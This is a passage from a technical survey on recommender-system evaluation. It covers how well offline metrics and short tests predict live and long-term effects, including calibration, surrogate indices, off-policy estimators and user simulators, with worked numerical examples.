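| Recall at 20 | Click-through rate | +0.90% | 0.87 to 0.93 |
| Order density at 20 | Share of clicks leading to an order | +1.26% | 0.33 to 2.19 |
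| Recall × order density | Units sold | +0.76% | 0.56 to 0.97 |
| Recall at 20 | Share of clicks leading to an order | −0.20% | −0.37 to −0.04 |

Better recall came with more clicks, but a smaller share of those clicks led to a purchase. Favouring recall still sold more units overall.

These relationships are less general than the narrow intervals suggest. The five policies lie on one curve, along which order density falls as recall rises. Any quantity that changes steadily along that curve would also have predicted the live results, including the weight that the researchers fed into the model. The intervals also treat impressions as independent, although Wilm and Normann assigned users to policies and each user produced many impressions. Their technique may be more useful than their metrics, because a platform could train a model on engagement and survey answers in the same way and learn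 which offline scores track live survey answers.

### Causes of disagreement

Offline and live results can disagree because the offline test is wrong, because the live test is wrong, or because they measure different things.

| Cause | What happens | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outcome | The offline score and the live test use different rewards | Recompute both with the same reward |
| Biased logs | The old policy decided which items could earn rewards | Repeat the estimate on a randomised part of the log |
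| Missing support | The log has no rewards for some of the candidate's items | Count those items |
| Interface and latency | Users see a different page, or wait longer, than the offline test assumes | Give some users the old policy with the new page or the same delay |
| Users who adapt | Tastes and habits change in response to the recommendations | Plot the live effect week by week |
| Interference between users | One group's policy affects the other group | Randomise whole regions or communities |
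| Noise in the A/B test | Chance favours the worse policy | Repeat the test, and compare two identical policies |

The travel agency had an interface problem. Its recommendations usually sat below the part of the page that visitors saw first, so the click-through rate depended on whether people scrolled as well as on how good the recommendations were. Users eventually visited a recommended tour 2,102 times but clicked on a recommendation only 928 times.

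*Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (Krauth, Dean and colleagues, 2020) tested 11 recommenders in six simulated environments, so its "online" results are ratings from simulated users. Offline scores predicted these ratings in every environment, although beyond a certain point better scores brought little improvement. In an environment where users grew fonder of topics they saw often, recommending the most popular items had about the same nDCG as recommending at random but led to much higher ratings. Recommending popular items had steered users towards a few topics, and average liking for two of these rose from about 3 to more than 4.5 out of 5. The advantage disappeared when the researchers fixed users' tastes, which a real platform cannot do.

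That result also raises the question of whether a policy deserves credit for ratings it earned by changing what people like. The overall agreement is probably higher than it would be on real platforms, because Krauth and colleagues drew their starting data evenly from all pairs of users and items to remove the bias of ordinary logs.

Interference can make the live test wrong. An A/B test assumes that the policy used for one group of users does not affect the other group, which Gilotte and colleagues call the isolation assumption. Suppose a shop has 100 discounted coats and normally sells 50 to each half of its customers. A candidate policy promotes the coats to one half, who buy 80 and leave 20 for the rest. The A/B test shows four times as many coat sales under the new policy, but releasing it to everyone would still sell only 100 coats. An off-policy estimate that ignores stock would make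 a similar mistake, so agreement between them does not prove that either is right.

Noise can even make the live test the less reliable of the two. Konishi and Ushiku (2026), in *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods*, show that A/B tests can pick the wrong algorithm more often than offline evaluation does. An offline comparison scores both policies on the same log, so a run of unusually keen users raises both scores and largely cancels out in the difference. In an A/B test the policies have different users, and their errors are independent. For two estimates with standard errors $s_1$ and $s_2$ and a correlation of ρ between their errors, the standard error of the difference is

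$$s_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 2\rho s_1 s_2}$$

Suppose one policy is truly 1% better than another. If each group in the A/B test has a standard error of 1%, the standard error of the difference is 1.41%, and the worse policy looks better 24% of the time. If each offline estimate has a standard error of 2% but their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference is 0.89%, and the worse policy looks better 13% of the time. This assumes the offline estimates are unbiased, which is often false. Konishi and Ushiku therefore propose an estimator that brings this kind of correlation into A/B tests.

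An A/A test compares two identical systems to show how much their results can differ without any change of policy. *Random performance differences between online recommender system algorithms* (2016) measured such differences in a live news recommendation contest.

### Calibrating an offline metric on past A/B tests

*Calibration* means using past tests to learn how much a given offline difference is worth in live terms. It takes five steps:

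1. Collect all past A/B tests that recorded the outcome of interest, including failures.
2. For each, compute the offline effect of the exact policy that went live, from a log that ends before the test began.
3. Pair it with the live effect, and record the standard error of both.
4. Set the newest tests aside, and use the older ones to choose the estimator, the cap and any other settings.
5. Apply the chosen method, unchanged, to the newest tests.

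Criteo's comparison differs from this procedure in the second step because its logs came from the same weeks as the live tests, so conditions had no time to change. Correlations would probably be somewhat lower when forecasting next month's result.

*Sign agreement* is the share of tests in which the offline and live effects have the same sign. It needs to be compared with a base rate. If 70% of past tests showed a live improvement, a rule that always predicts improvement is right 70% of the time. Tests whose live effect is too close to zero to call belong in a separate category, since their sign is mostly due to chance.

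Sign agreement ignores the size of effects, which the *calibration slope* $b$ captures:

$$\Delta_{\text{live}} = a + b\,\Delta_{\text{offline}}$$

A perfectly calibrated method has $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. Spotify's 2018 figures show that a useful method can be far from this. The 11 alternatives beat the baseline by 17% to 56% live, but the self-normalised estimator predicted gains of 45% to 168%. A line fitted through the 11 pairs has a slope of 0.17 and an intercept of 22 percentage points, so an estimated gain of 100% corresponds to a live gain of about 39%. The estimator got all 11 signs right, but so would a rule that always predicted improvement. The line also predicts a live gain of 22% for a candidate with no estimated gain, which would be absurd as a general rule. This happens because all 11 systems were compared with one weak baseline, so a calibration set should contain tests against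 many baselines.

Noise affects the slope and the correlation differently. Noise in the live effects scatters the points without biasing the slope, while noise in the offline effects makes the slope too small. Both kinds lower the correlation. The correction uses the *reliability* λ, which is the share of the variance in measured effects that comes from real differences between policies. If the typical standard error is $s$,

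$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{s^2}{\text{variance of the measured effects}}, \qquad b_{\text{true}} = \frac{b}{\lambda_{\text{offline}}}, \qquad r_{\text{true}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\lambda_{\text{offline}}\,\lambda_{\text{live}}}}$$

Suppose measured offline effects have a standard deviation of 1.0% and a typical standard error of 0.6%, and measured live effects have 0.5% and 0.3%. Both reliabilities are then 0.64. Correcting for noise raises a measured correlation of 0.45 to 0.70 and a measured slope of 0.225 to 0.35. The corrected numbers show how good the metric would be with unlimited data. The uncorrected slope is the right one for predicting the live result of a new candidate whose offline estimate is as noisy as the old ones, because it already allows for that noise. The correction assumes that the offline and live errors are independent, so the two measurements should not share users.

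Even a long record leaves considerable uncertainty. With 40 tests, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.7. If the method correctly predicts the sign of 8 of 10 held-out results, the 95% interval for its true accuracy is 44% to 97%. Holding out the newest tests is still worthwhile because it shows whether offline results still track live results after changes to the platform. It also exposes settings that fit only the older tests, as β = 0.3 might.

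Past tests are also a biased sample if the platform used the offline metric to decide what to test. Few of the tested candidates will have low scores, so the platform can't tell from past tests how many good ideas the metric rejected. It could estimate this by live-testing a few randomly chosen rejects that pose no particular risk. Peska and Vojtas did something similar by deliberately including variants that scored badly.

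### From small changes to a new objective

Most A/B tests compare two slightly different rankers. They share most of their recommendations, their candidate items and their objective, so many causes of disagreement between offline and live results affect both equally and cancel out. These causes no longer cancel out when one ranker has a radically different objective, because its recommendations have less support in the log, users have more to adapt to, and the logging policy's influence on the data favours one ranker over the other.

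The slope of a calibration line learned from adjustments to one algorithm may also be wrong for another. Maksai and colleagues plotted offline measures against each other for the three recommenders in their swissinfo.ch data, and each recommender's points formed a separate cluster. They concluded that the relationship between measures might differ from one algorithm to another.

An evaluator can check whether past tests cover a new candidate by measuring how far each tested policy departed from the one it was compared with, for example by the share of the top ten items that changed. If past tests changed between 2% and 15% of the top ten and the candidate changes 60%, the calibration has no data on changes that large. The evaluator could collect some by adding the new objective to the old formula with a small weight and raising the weight over several live tests. Each test would also show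 whether the offline method still predicts live results as the weight increases.

The larger gap in the evidence is the narrow range of outcomes measured. The live results above are clicks, streams, visits and sales, and the simulated ones are ratings. In *Revisiting Offline Evaluation for Implicit-Feedback Recommender Systems* (2019), Jeunen names moving beyond clicks as one of three areas where offline evaluation most needs to improve. A few user studies have asked people about quality instead. In *Offline Performance vs. Subjective Quality Experience* (2017), Jannach and Lerche compared offline accuracy with perceived quality for video game recommendations. In Ludewig and Jannach's *User-Centric Evaluation of Session-Based Recommendations for an Automated Radio Station* (2019), listeners judged fairly simple methods at least as good as a complex neural network or Spotify's recommendations,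 although the simple methods tended to play popular tracks and may have led to less discovery. None of these comparisons covers hostility, well-being or how well informed people are.

An offline test's accuracy at predicting clicks is therefore little reason to trust its estimate of social value. That accuracy may even make a reform look worse, because the test will correctly predict that a less provocative feed gets fewer clicks.

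Calibrating offline metrics against survey outcomes is possible but slow. If a test has a million users per group and 0.6% of them answer, the standard error of the difference is about 0.018 standard deviations. If the true effects of past policies typically differed by 0.02 standard deviations, only about 55% of the variation in measured live effects would come from real differences between policies, and even a perfect offline predictor of the true effects would have a correlation of only 0.74 with the measured ones. To build a record for calibration, a platform needs to include the same survey questions in all its A/B tests for years, even tests of changes unrelated to the new objective.

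## Predicting long-term effects from short-term ones

Offline estimates and short live tests measure how people respond within minutes, days or at most a few weeks. Many outcomes reformers care about, such as trust in a news feed or the decision to keep using an app, take months to change. Platforms have the same problem with their own goals. In the standard case for Sigerson and colleagues, a platform uses seven days of clicks, likes and return visits to predict how a ranking change will affect the number of daily users in six months.

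### The surrogate index

A *surrogate index* combines several short-term measures into one prediction of a long-term outcome. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, set out the method, which has three steps:

1. Take historical data that record both short-term outcomes, such as clicks and survey answers, and the long-term outcome, such as whether people still used the app six months later. Fit a model that predicts the long-term outcome from the short-term ones.
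2. Run a short experiment, and use the model to predict the long-term outcome of every user in both groups.
3. Subtract the average prediction under the old policy from the average under the candidate policy.

If the model is linear and gives measure $k$ a weight of $\beta_k$, this amounts to multiplying each short-term effect $\Delta_k$ by its weight and adding up the results:

$$\hat\Delta_{\text{long}} = \sum_k \beta_k\,\Delta_k$$

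An evaluator who has not run a live test can predict long-term effects from off-policy estimates of the short-term ones, but any errors in those estimates carry over to the prediction.

Suppose a candidate policy lowers the click rate by 2 percentage points and raises the share of satisfied users by 1 point. In the historical data, each additional point of click rate is associated with a 0.10-point increase in six-month retention, and each additional point in the share of satisfied users with a 0.30-point increase. The predicted effect on retention is −2 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.30 = +0.1 points, or one extra user retained per thousand.

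*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions behind predicting long-term effects from short-term ones. The first is that the short experiment assigns users to policies without bias, which randomisation ensures. The second, *surrogacy*, is that a user's policy gives no further information about the long-term outcome once the user's short-term outcomes and background are known. The third, *comparability*, is that short-term and long-term outcomes are related in the same way in the historical data and in the new experiment.

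Surrogacy is a demanding assumption. Bibaut, Kallus and Lal (2024) point out in *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* that it requires full mediation, meaning that the policy affects the long-term outcome only through the measured short-term ones, and no hidden confounding, meaning that nothing unmeasured affects both the short-term and long-term outcomes.

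Confounding can reverse the result of the example. Suppose free time is the only reason click rates differ, and people with plenty of it have a click rate 10 points higher than busy people. The extra clicks raise their retention by 1 point, and the free time raises it by another point regardless of clicks. A regression without data on free time attributes both points to clicks and gives clicks a weight of 0.20 instead of 0.10. The predicted effect on retention becomes −2 × 0.20 + 1 × 0.30 = −0.1 points, so a policy that improves retention appears to reduce it. The prediction turns negative once the click weight exceeds 0.15, and an evaluator should calculate this break-even value before relying on a prediction.

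The confidence interval does not reflect this error. If both short-term effects have a standard error of 0.1 points, the 95% interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.16 with the correct weight and from about −0.17 to −0.03 with the inflated one. Both results are statistically significant, but they have opposite signs. Sigerson and colleagues warn that surrogate indices often have misleadingly narrow intervals, which leave out uncertainty about confounding.

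Full mediation fails if the policy affects the long-term outcome in a way that the short-term measures miss. For example, a calmer feed might prevent a quarrel that would have made someone quit in the third month. Adding more short-term measures makes full mediation more plausible, but they can't capture events that happen after the measurements are taken. Sigerson and colleagues note that a permanent change to an algorithm violates the assumption by definition, because it keeps affecting people after the test ends.

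Comparability fails when the new change works differently from the old ones. One workshop participant gave the example of a platform where engagement on day 7 had predicted engagement on day 60. If the platform then sends everyone a notification every seven days, it can raise day-7 engagement without creating the habit that this engagement used to reflect.

The method has nevertheless worked well in some settings. Athey and colleagues found that employment in the first six quarters after a Californian job training programme could have predicted its effect on average employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than when estimating the effect directly from the nine-year data. In *Targeting for Long-Term Outcomes* (Yang, Eckles and colleagues, 2020), predictions made after the first month were indistinguishable from estimates based on 18 months of actual revenue.

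### Netflix's 200 tests

The simplest surrogate for a long-term outcome is an early measurement of the same outcome, called an *auto-surrogate*. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, checked how well this works at Netflix. They used data on 1,098 versions, or *arms*, from 200 tests of personalisation algorithms. For each arm, a linear model used the first 14 days of an outcome to predict its daily average over 63 days. They then compared the predicted effect with the measured one.

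The two agreed about 95% of the time on whether an effect was statistically significant and in which direction. The researchers also asked which arms Netflix would have launched if it launched every arm with a significantly positive effect. Of the arms that the 14-day prediction would have launched, 79% also passed on the 63-day measurement. This is the method's *precision*. Its *recall* was 65%, meaning that it would have launched 65% of the arms that passed on the 63-day measurement. (The abstract loosely calls both figures recall.)

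A method can agree with the truth 95% of the time and still miss a third of the winners because most changes have no detectable effect. Suppose 100 of 1,000 arms are winners and the other 900 have no detectable effect. With the Netflix precision and recall, launching arms based on the prediction would mean launching about 82, of which 65 are winners and 17 are not. The 17 false launches and 35 missed winners add up to 52 errors in 1,000, or about 95% agreement. Never launching anything would give 90% agreement.

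Missing some winners may be acceptable if tests are much shorter. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix could make up for the missed winners by running about 53% more tests, and that cutting tests from two months to two weeks would make room for up to four times as many. No arm recommended on the basis of the prediction turned out to be significantly harmful. But the calculation holds only if one winner can replace another. If the missed winners are mostly changes whose benefits build up slowly, such as better content, running more short tests will keep missing that kind of change.

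The test was also fairly easy. The 63-day average includes the 14 days of data that the model used, which make up 22% of it. Both estimates also came from the same users, so they shared much of their random error. The results are weaker evidence about whether two weeks of data can predict the following seven weeks, and they provide no evidence about effects after a year.

Participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop agreed that more complicated indices often fail to beat an auto-surrogate. They mostly judged this by whether the two led to the same decision, which is less demanding than predicting the size of the effect. They also listed situations where auto-surrogates do badly, including radical changes to an existing product.

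### When early and late effects disagree

Effects often change in size over time. At Pinterest, a change to notification badges raised daily users by 7% at first, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. Other effects grow. Workshop participants said the effect of a ranking change on a social platform's daily users can take about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect approaches its final size along an exponential curve, it will be only about 28% of that size on day 14.

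Changes of sign are rarer. Microsoft reported in 2012 that it could find no experiment where a significant result in one direction later became significant in the other. Most workshop participants were not very worried about reversals, and thought the public literature exaggerates them because they make better stories. However, they said reversals are more common in aggressive monetisation in games, some pricing experiments, and changes to signals of content quality or relevance. Proposals to make recommenders better for users and society often belong to the last group.

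The table includes the Facebook and YouTube experiments mentioned earlier.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed several quality terms from the ranking for a random group | About 0.4% more posts viewed after one month | Less activity after two years |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time recovered and rose relative to a comparison group by three months |
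| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent | More time spent after a year |
| YouTube stopped maximising clicks alone and added watch time (2012) | Fewer clicks | Higher retention |
| Bing deliberately made search results less relevant | More effort spent refining searches | Users came back less often |

Relying on an auto-surrogate would have favoured the wrong decision in the first two cases. At Facebook it would have favoured removing the protections against clickbait for everyone, and at YouTube, rejecting the demotion.

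*Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) argues that engagement measures how appealing an item is at first sight, and that the most appealing items are often disappointing. People click on a misleading headline today, but they start opening the app less only after many disappointments. A short test therefore records the extra clicks from clickbait but misses most of the later drop in app use.

Some worthwhile reforms may never win users back, however long the platform waits. Cunningham separates low-quality content, such as spam and misleading headlines, from what he calls sensitive content, which includes abuse, hate speech and extremely partisan politics. Demoting low-quality content typically helps retention, but demoting sensitive content often hurts it. So a policy that makes political posts less hostile could lose users in both the short and the long run and still be good for society.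 An index that predicts retention would correctly predict the loss but wouldn't help decide whether the policy is worth it.

The cases also don't establish how often the early effects of quality changes later reverse. There are only a few, and they became public partly because they were surprising. Sigerson and colleagues say systematic evidence on how effects develop is scarce. An early fall in engagement is weak evidence against a quality improvement, but it isn't evidence for one.

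### Learning the weights from past experiments

Confounding is a problem when the weights come from ordinary historical data, because people who click more differ in other ways from people who click less. In a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, analysts compared the measured effects with the predictions of various observational methods. The predictions were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign, even with detailed controls. Sigerson and colleagues therefore prefer to learn the weights from past experiments, by checking whether the policies that raised short-term clicks also raised long-term retention.

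This requires at least as many long experiments as there are measures in the index, and many organisations have too few. Chance differences between groups can also make the results misleading. If the treatment group happens to contain slightly keener users, they will click more in the first week and also stay longer, so more clicks will seem to lead to better retention even if the policy did nothing. Across many experiments with small true effects, this shared error can produce a strong but spurious relationship. An evaluator can check for this by randomly reshuffling the group labels and repeating the analysis, since any relationship that remains must come from noise.

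One remedy is to split each experiment's users at random into two halves and compare the effect on clicks in one half with the effect on retention in the other, so that the errors in the two estimates are independent. Noise in the click effects still makes the weight too small, but the reliability correction from the previous section can fix this.

*Many Hands Make Light Work* (Hartog, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses 196 past experiments at the delivery company DoorDash to predict a new experiment's effect on day 55 from its daily effects on days 6 to 19. The method finds the past experiments whose early effects followed the most similar pattern, then fits a regression to them. It predicted later effects more accurately than methods that model outcomes in the treatment and control groups and take the difference.

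Their data also give reason to doubt the usual assumptions. If surrogacy and comparability held and the relationship were linear, treatment effects would follow the same trend over time as the outcomes themselves, but the data were clearly inconsistent with this (p = 0.00002). The researchers then tested about 1,000 metrics to see whether experiments with similar early effects developed differently from the rest, and found a statistically significant difference for 77% of the metrics.

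Matching on early effects could be risky for a new objective. A policy that removes clickbait and a policy that recommends worse items may both lower clicks by 2% in the first three weeks, and the method would treat them as similar. Hartog and colleagues say platforms can also match on other facts about an experiment, such as the region or the type of metric. A reformer would benefit most from matching on the type of change, so that earlier quality improvements predict the effect of the next one.

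### Blending a proxy with the main metric

Sometimes a test does measure the outcome that matters, but too noisily to be of much use on its own. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, proposes judging such tests by a weighted average of the main metric (the "north star") and a more sensitive proxy. If $\hat P$ is the estimated effect on the proxy and $\hat Y$ the estimated effect on the main metric, the blend is

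$$\hat Z = a\,\hat P + (1-a)\,\hat Y$$

The best value of $a$ depends on the size of the test. In a small test, the main metric is mostly noise, so the proxy should get more weight. As the test grows, the weight should move to the main metric.

Chou applied this to 15 Netflix tests with 50 arms, where the main metric was plays and the proxy was clicks. Clicks were about six times as sensitive as plays. The best blend used only clicks in tests with fewer than about 2 million users per arm. The weight on plays rose to 48% at 5 million users per arm and about 90% at 25 million. In tests large enough for the blend to use both metrics, it had a higher expected return than either metric alone, although Chou calculated these returns from a model fitted to the same tests.

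Relying on clicks alone as a proxy for plays gets riskier as tests include more users. Many changes have no effect on plays but slightly raise or lower clicks, and a large enough test will detect even tiny shifts. In Chou's simulations, the share of useless changes that passed a proxy-only rule rose with sample size. With unlimited users it would approach one half, since about half of the useless changes raise clicks.

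When an objective is based on surveys, the main metric may be so noisy that the method's best blend depends mostly on a behavioural proxy. At a response rate of 0.6%, a test with 5 million users per arm yields only 30,000 answers per arm. If the proxy is clicks, the test would largely evaluate the new objective by the measure it was meant to replace. A predicted survey answer would be a better proxy, provided that in past experiments the effects on predicted answers correlated with the effects on real ones.

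### Long-term off-policy evaluation

A surrogate index normally needs a short experiment. Saito, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, estimate long-term effects from old logs alone, so no user has to see the candidate policy. The logs must record the item shown $a$, the short-term outcome $s$ and the long-term reward $r$. The estimator is

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\frac{\pi(s_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(s_i\mid x_i)}\bigl(r_i-\hat h(x_i,a_i,s_i)\bigr)+\hat h(x_i,\pi)\right]$$

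This resembles the doubly robust estimator, but the weight is the ratio of the short-term outcome's probabilities under the two policies, not the ratio of the probabilities of showing the item. The model $\hat h$ accounts for any effect the item has on the long-term reward beyond its effect on the short-term outcome, and $\hat h(x_i,\pi)$ is the model's average prediction under the candidate policy.

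In the earlier log of 1,000 showings, ordinary re-weighting gives each showing of item A a weight of 0.5 and each showing of item B a weight of 3, for an effective sample size of 500. Suppose the short-term outcome is the answer to "was this worth your time?" and the candidate policy would raise the share of "yes" answers from 13% to 19%. Re-weighting by this outcome gives each "yes" record a weight of 0.19/0.13 = 1.46 and each "no" record a weight of 0.81/0.87 = 0.93. These weights are closer to 1, so the effective sample size rises to 969.

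Suppose that 60% of people who answer "yes" and 40% of people who answer "no" are still users six months later. If the items affect retention only through the answers, the candidate policy raises retention from 42.6% to 43.8%. If B also raises retention by 5 points regardless of the answer, the true improvement is 3.2 points, but weighting by answers alone would give an estimate of only about 1.3. Using the model $\hat h$ recovers the rest if it correctly predicts that retention is 5 points higher with B than with A among people who gave the same answer.

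Saito and colleagues prove that the estimator is unbiased if either surrogacy holds or the model gets such differences between items right. This is a weaker condition than surrogacy alone. The method still needs correct propensities and support, and it assumes that the distribution of short-term and long-term outcomes stays the same between when the log was collected and when the policy will run. The researchers mention seasonal changes in musical taste as a likely violation of this assumption.

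The log links each recommendation to an outcome weeks later, but the old policy chose nearly everything the user saw in between. The estimate therefore cannot capture the effect of months under the new policy, which is important when a policy is meant to change habits. Estimating that effect may require simulating how preferences change.

The researchers compared the method's estimates with the results of a three-week live test of three policies on about 4 million users of a music streaming service. The short-term outcomes were streams, clicks, likes and dislikes after one week, and the "long-term" outcome was streams in week three. Compared with the method, the ordinary doubly robust estimator had 9% to 15% higher squared error, and a surrogate prediction had 11% to 19% higher squared error. These gains are modest, and the test was shorter than many ordinary A/B tests.

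### The case for running some long experiments

Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is "simply no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment". A platform needs at least a few such experiments to check any surrogate, because otherwise it has no measured long-term effects to compare with the predictions. At least seven platforms run some tests of single features for three months or more. Airbnb's pricing tests typically last about four months, and Facebook and Pinterest have each run a notification experiment for over a year.

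Long experiments have problems too. Platforms often keep adding changes to the group under test, so the final result reflects all the changes combined rather than the original one. They also tend to stop tests with very bad early results and keep long-term comparison groups for their most important changes, so the experiments that run long are an unrepresentative sample. This selection is especially harmful to research on content quality, because a platform that stops testing every quality improvement when watch time falls in the third week will never find out which of those losses would have reversed by the third month.

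## Simulating users with explicit models

Evaluators who cannot run a long experiment can simulate one. A *simulator* is a program that stands in for users and their environment and responds to recommendations. An evaluator can run a candidate policy on it for simulated years without exposing anyone. In an explicit simulator, researchers write down the rules of user behaviour as equations, though they may estimate some of the numbers from data. (Other simulators have a language model play the user.)

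Drawing on their experience at Booking.com, Bernardi, Batra and Bruscantini (2021) argue in *Simulations in Recommender Systems* that simulation appeals to companies because it speeds up development. But *From Ranked Lists to Carousels* (2022) notes that researchers mostly use simulation to explore how recommenders affect behaviour, and seldom to compare systems.

### The parts of a simulator

The *items* have features such as topic or political leaning. Each simulated user has a *state*, which may include tastes, boredom and past choices, and the recommender sees only part of it. A *choice model* gives the probability that the user picks each item on offer. The most common one is the softmax, or logit, rule:

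$$P(i) = \frac{e^{V_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{V_j/\tau}}$$

Here $V_i$ is the item's value to the user and $\tau$ sets how random the choices are. Suppose the housing explainer from the earlier example is worth 2 to a user, the friend's photograph 1 and the political argument 0. With τ = 1, the user picks them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. With τ = 0.5, the explainer's share rises to 87%.

A *transition rule* changes the user's state after exposure. If each argument the user reads raises the value of arguments by 0.1, ten of them raise it from 0 to 1, and the share of arguments rises from 9% to 21%. If each one instead lowers the value by 0.1, because the user tires of arguments, the share falls below 4% after ten.

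The simulation runs these parts in a loop. The recommender ranks items, the choice model picks one, the transition rule updates the user, and the program logs the choice. The recommender retrains on that log at set intervals. Because the program holds every user's true tastes, an evaluator can also measure things that no platform's log contains, such as whether users got what they really wanted.

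### One assumed number can decide the result

Suppose an objective based on clicks earns 0.5 clicks a visit, and one based on predicted satisfaction earns 0.3. After each visit, the user returns with probability $p$ and otherwise leaves for good. The average number of visits is $1/(1-p)$, so an objective that earns $c$ clicks a visit earns

$$\text{lifetime clicks} = \frac{c}{1-p}$$

If 90% of users return after each visit under both objectives, they make ten visits on average, with a total of 3 clicks per user under the satisfaction objective and 5 under the other. If the satisfaction objective raises the return rate to 95%, its users make 20 visits on average and click 6 times. At 0.3 clicks per visit, it matches the other objective's 5 clicks when 0.3/(1 − p) = 5, where p is the return rate, which gives p = 94%.

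No log contains the return rate for the new objective, so the simulator's developer had to assume one, perhaps through a rule linking satisfaction to return. The click objective wins if the assumed rate is 93% but loses if it is 95%, so the result of the comparison depends on that assumption.

### Existing simulators

Most well-known simulators come from research on reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error to maximise reward over many steps. According to *Balancing Consumer and Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2022), a main goal of RecSim, RecoGym and similar programs is to evaluate such policies without complex and expensive field tests.

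| Simulator | What it models | Where the behaviour comes from |
|---|---|---|
| RecSim | Users and items with visible and hidden features, and how users choose from a short list | Distributions that the researcher specifies |
| RecSim NG | Users, content creators and recommenders that affect one another, with explicit uncertainty | Rules that the researcher writes; the software can estimate their parameters from data |
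| RecoGym | Shoppers who alternate between browsing products and seeing them in advertisements | Invented parameters |
| Virtual-Taobao | Customers of the Chinese shopping site Taobao, including what they click and when they leave | Learned from the site's logs |
| KuaiSim | Viewers on Kuaishou, including several kinds of reaction, leaving and coming back | Learned from the platform's logs |

*Interactive Search Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) criticises RecSim's user and item models as too simple, and doubts that its distributions can be accurate without enough data. A simulator fitted to a platform's logs should resemble that platform's users more closely, but it is less useful for other platforms. It also has little data to learn from where the logs contain few or none of the recommendations a candidate policy would make.

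Some parts of a simulator can come from data while the researcher assumes the rest. SMORES, the simulator used in *Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem* (Buhayh, Canel and colleagues, 2026), takes users' tastes from real data on films, books and games. It lets simulated users switch to a competing recommender when their average satisfaction falls below 0.2, but that threshold is an assumption. Most researchers had been building their own simulators from scratch, so *T-RECS* (2021) offers shared, tested code for studying social effects.

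### An engagement objective in a toy society

Carvalho's toy simulation compares two objectives. Its users form a network and play the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. Two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn nothing. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Users tend to copy neighbours who earn more. A user linked to a defector may replace that neighbour with someone the recommender suggests. The engagement objective is the number of these replacements, and the "aligned" objective is the number of users who cooperate at the end.

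The objectives conflict because users want a new neighbour only when they have one who defects, so requests stop once everybody cooperates. Policies trained for engagement left few cooperators in networks of 10, 100 and 500 users, although in networks of 30 the best of them left about half the users cooperating. One seemingly fair rule, which introduced cooperators to cooperators and defectors to defectors, produced less cooperation than random suggestions. Carvalho suspects, but did not test, that defectors had less chance to become cooperators when they were grouped together.

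In a further experiment, users could also copy a neighbour's recommender. A recommender that suggested cooperators started with 10% of users and ended with 57%, while the engagement recommender did not spread. This is weak evidence that competition would drive out engagement-maximising recommenders, because Carvalho used hand-written rules here instead of trained policies, and the rule that stood in for engagement maximisation suggested people at random.

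The simulation clearly shows how a recommender optimized for engagement could score higher when users are dissatisfied. Whether real engagement works this way depends on why people use a platform, and the model assumes those reasons.

### Does retraining make people more alike?

Real recommenders keep retraining on choices that they influenced. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated this in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. Their 100 users have fixed tastes, know roughly 98% of each item's value to them, and choose exactly one new item at every step. Users find items less attractive the lower they are ranked, so a user picks the tenth item over the first only if it is worth more than six times as much.

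When the recommenders trained only once, similar users' choices became slightly more alike and then recovered. When they retrained at every step, all four standard algorithms made similar users' choices more alike than an ideal recommender would have, without a matching gain in the value users got from their choices. Users who got less value than under the ideal recommender tended to be those whose choices had converged most.

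In *Simulation as Experiment*, Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) rebuilt this simulation. It took them months of trial and error, even though the published description was detailed. Chaney and colleagues had measured sameness by pairing each user with the person the algorithm rated most similar. Winecoff and colleagues at first paired users by their true tastes instead, a difference of one line in hundreds of lines of code. By that measure, two of the algorithms made people less alike than the ideal recommender did. Both measures are reasonable, but they support opposite conclusions. Chaney and colleagues' result is somewhat more robust than this suggests, because they also paired users at random and again found too much sameness.

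*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) uses real purchase data to simulate 2,191 Amazon customers over two years. The simulated customers shop on the same days and in the same quantities as the real ones did. For each purchase, a customer follows a recommendation with a fixed probability, the *adoption rate*. Otherwise the customer chooses without a recommendation from a set of products that are 40% popular, 40% from the customer's own history and 20% unfamiliar. The recommenders retrain every month.

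After two years, each customer's purchases were more evenly spread across products with full adoption than with none. The Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 to 1, was 11% to 35% lower, depending on the algorithm. For most algorithms, however, total demand was more concentrated on a few products.

*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), by the same group, follows each simulation over time and adds data from the music service Last.fm. At every adoption rate, individual consumption became more concentrated as the months passed. Barlacchi and colleagues therefore call the apparent increase in individual diversity illusory, and attribute the decline in diversity to the feedback loop.

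The evidence does not support blaming recommendations for the decline. The adoption rates included zero, and recommendations cannot narrow the choices of people who never follow them. A more likely cause is the rule that draws 40% of the options from a customer's own history.

The comparison with unaided shopping is also less informative than it looks, because the formula for unaided choices doesn't measure how well a particular item suits a particular customer. An item's value in the formula depends on its popularity, its rarity, random noise and the customer's average activity, but the last term is the same for every item and so cancels out of the softmax. The researchers call the choice model a structured null model, and the 2025 study acknowledges that the model ignores prices, brand loyalty and novelty-seeking.

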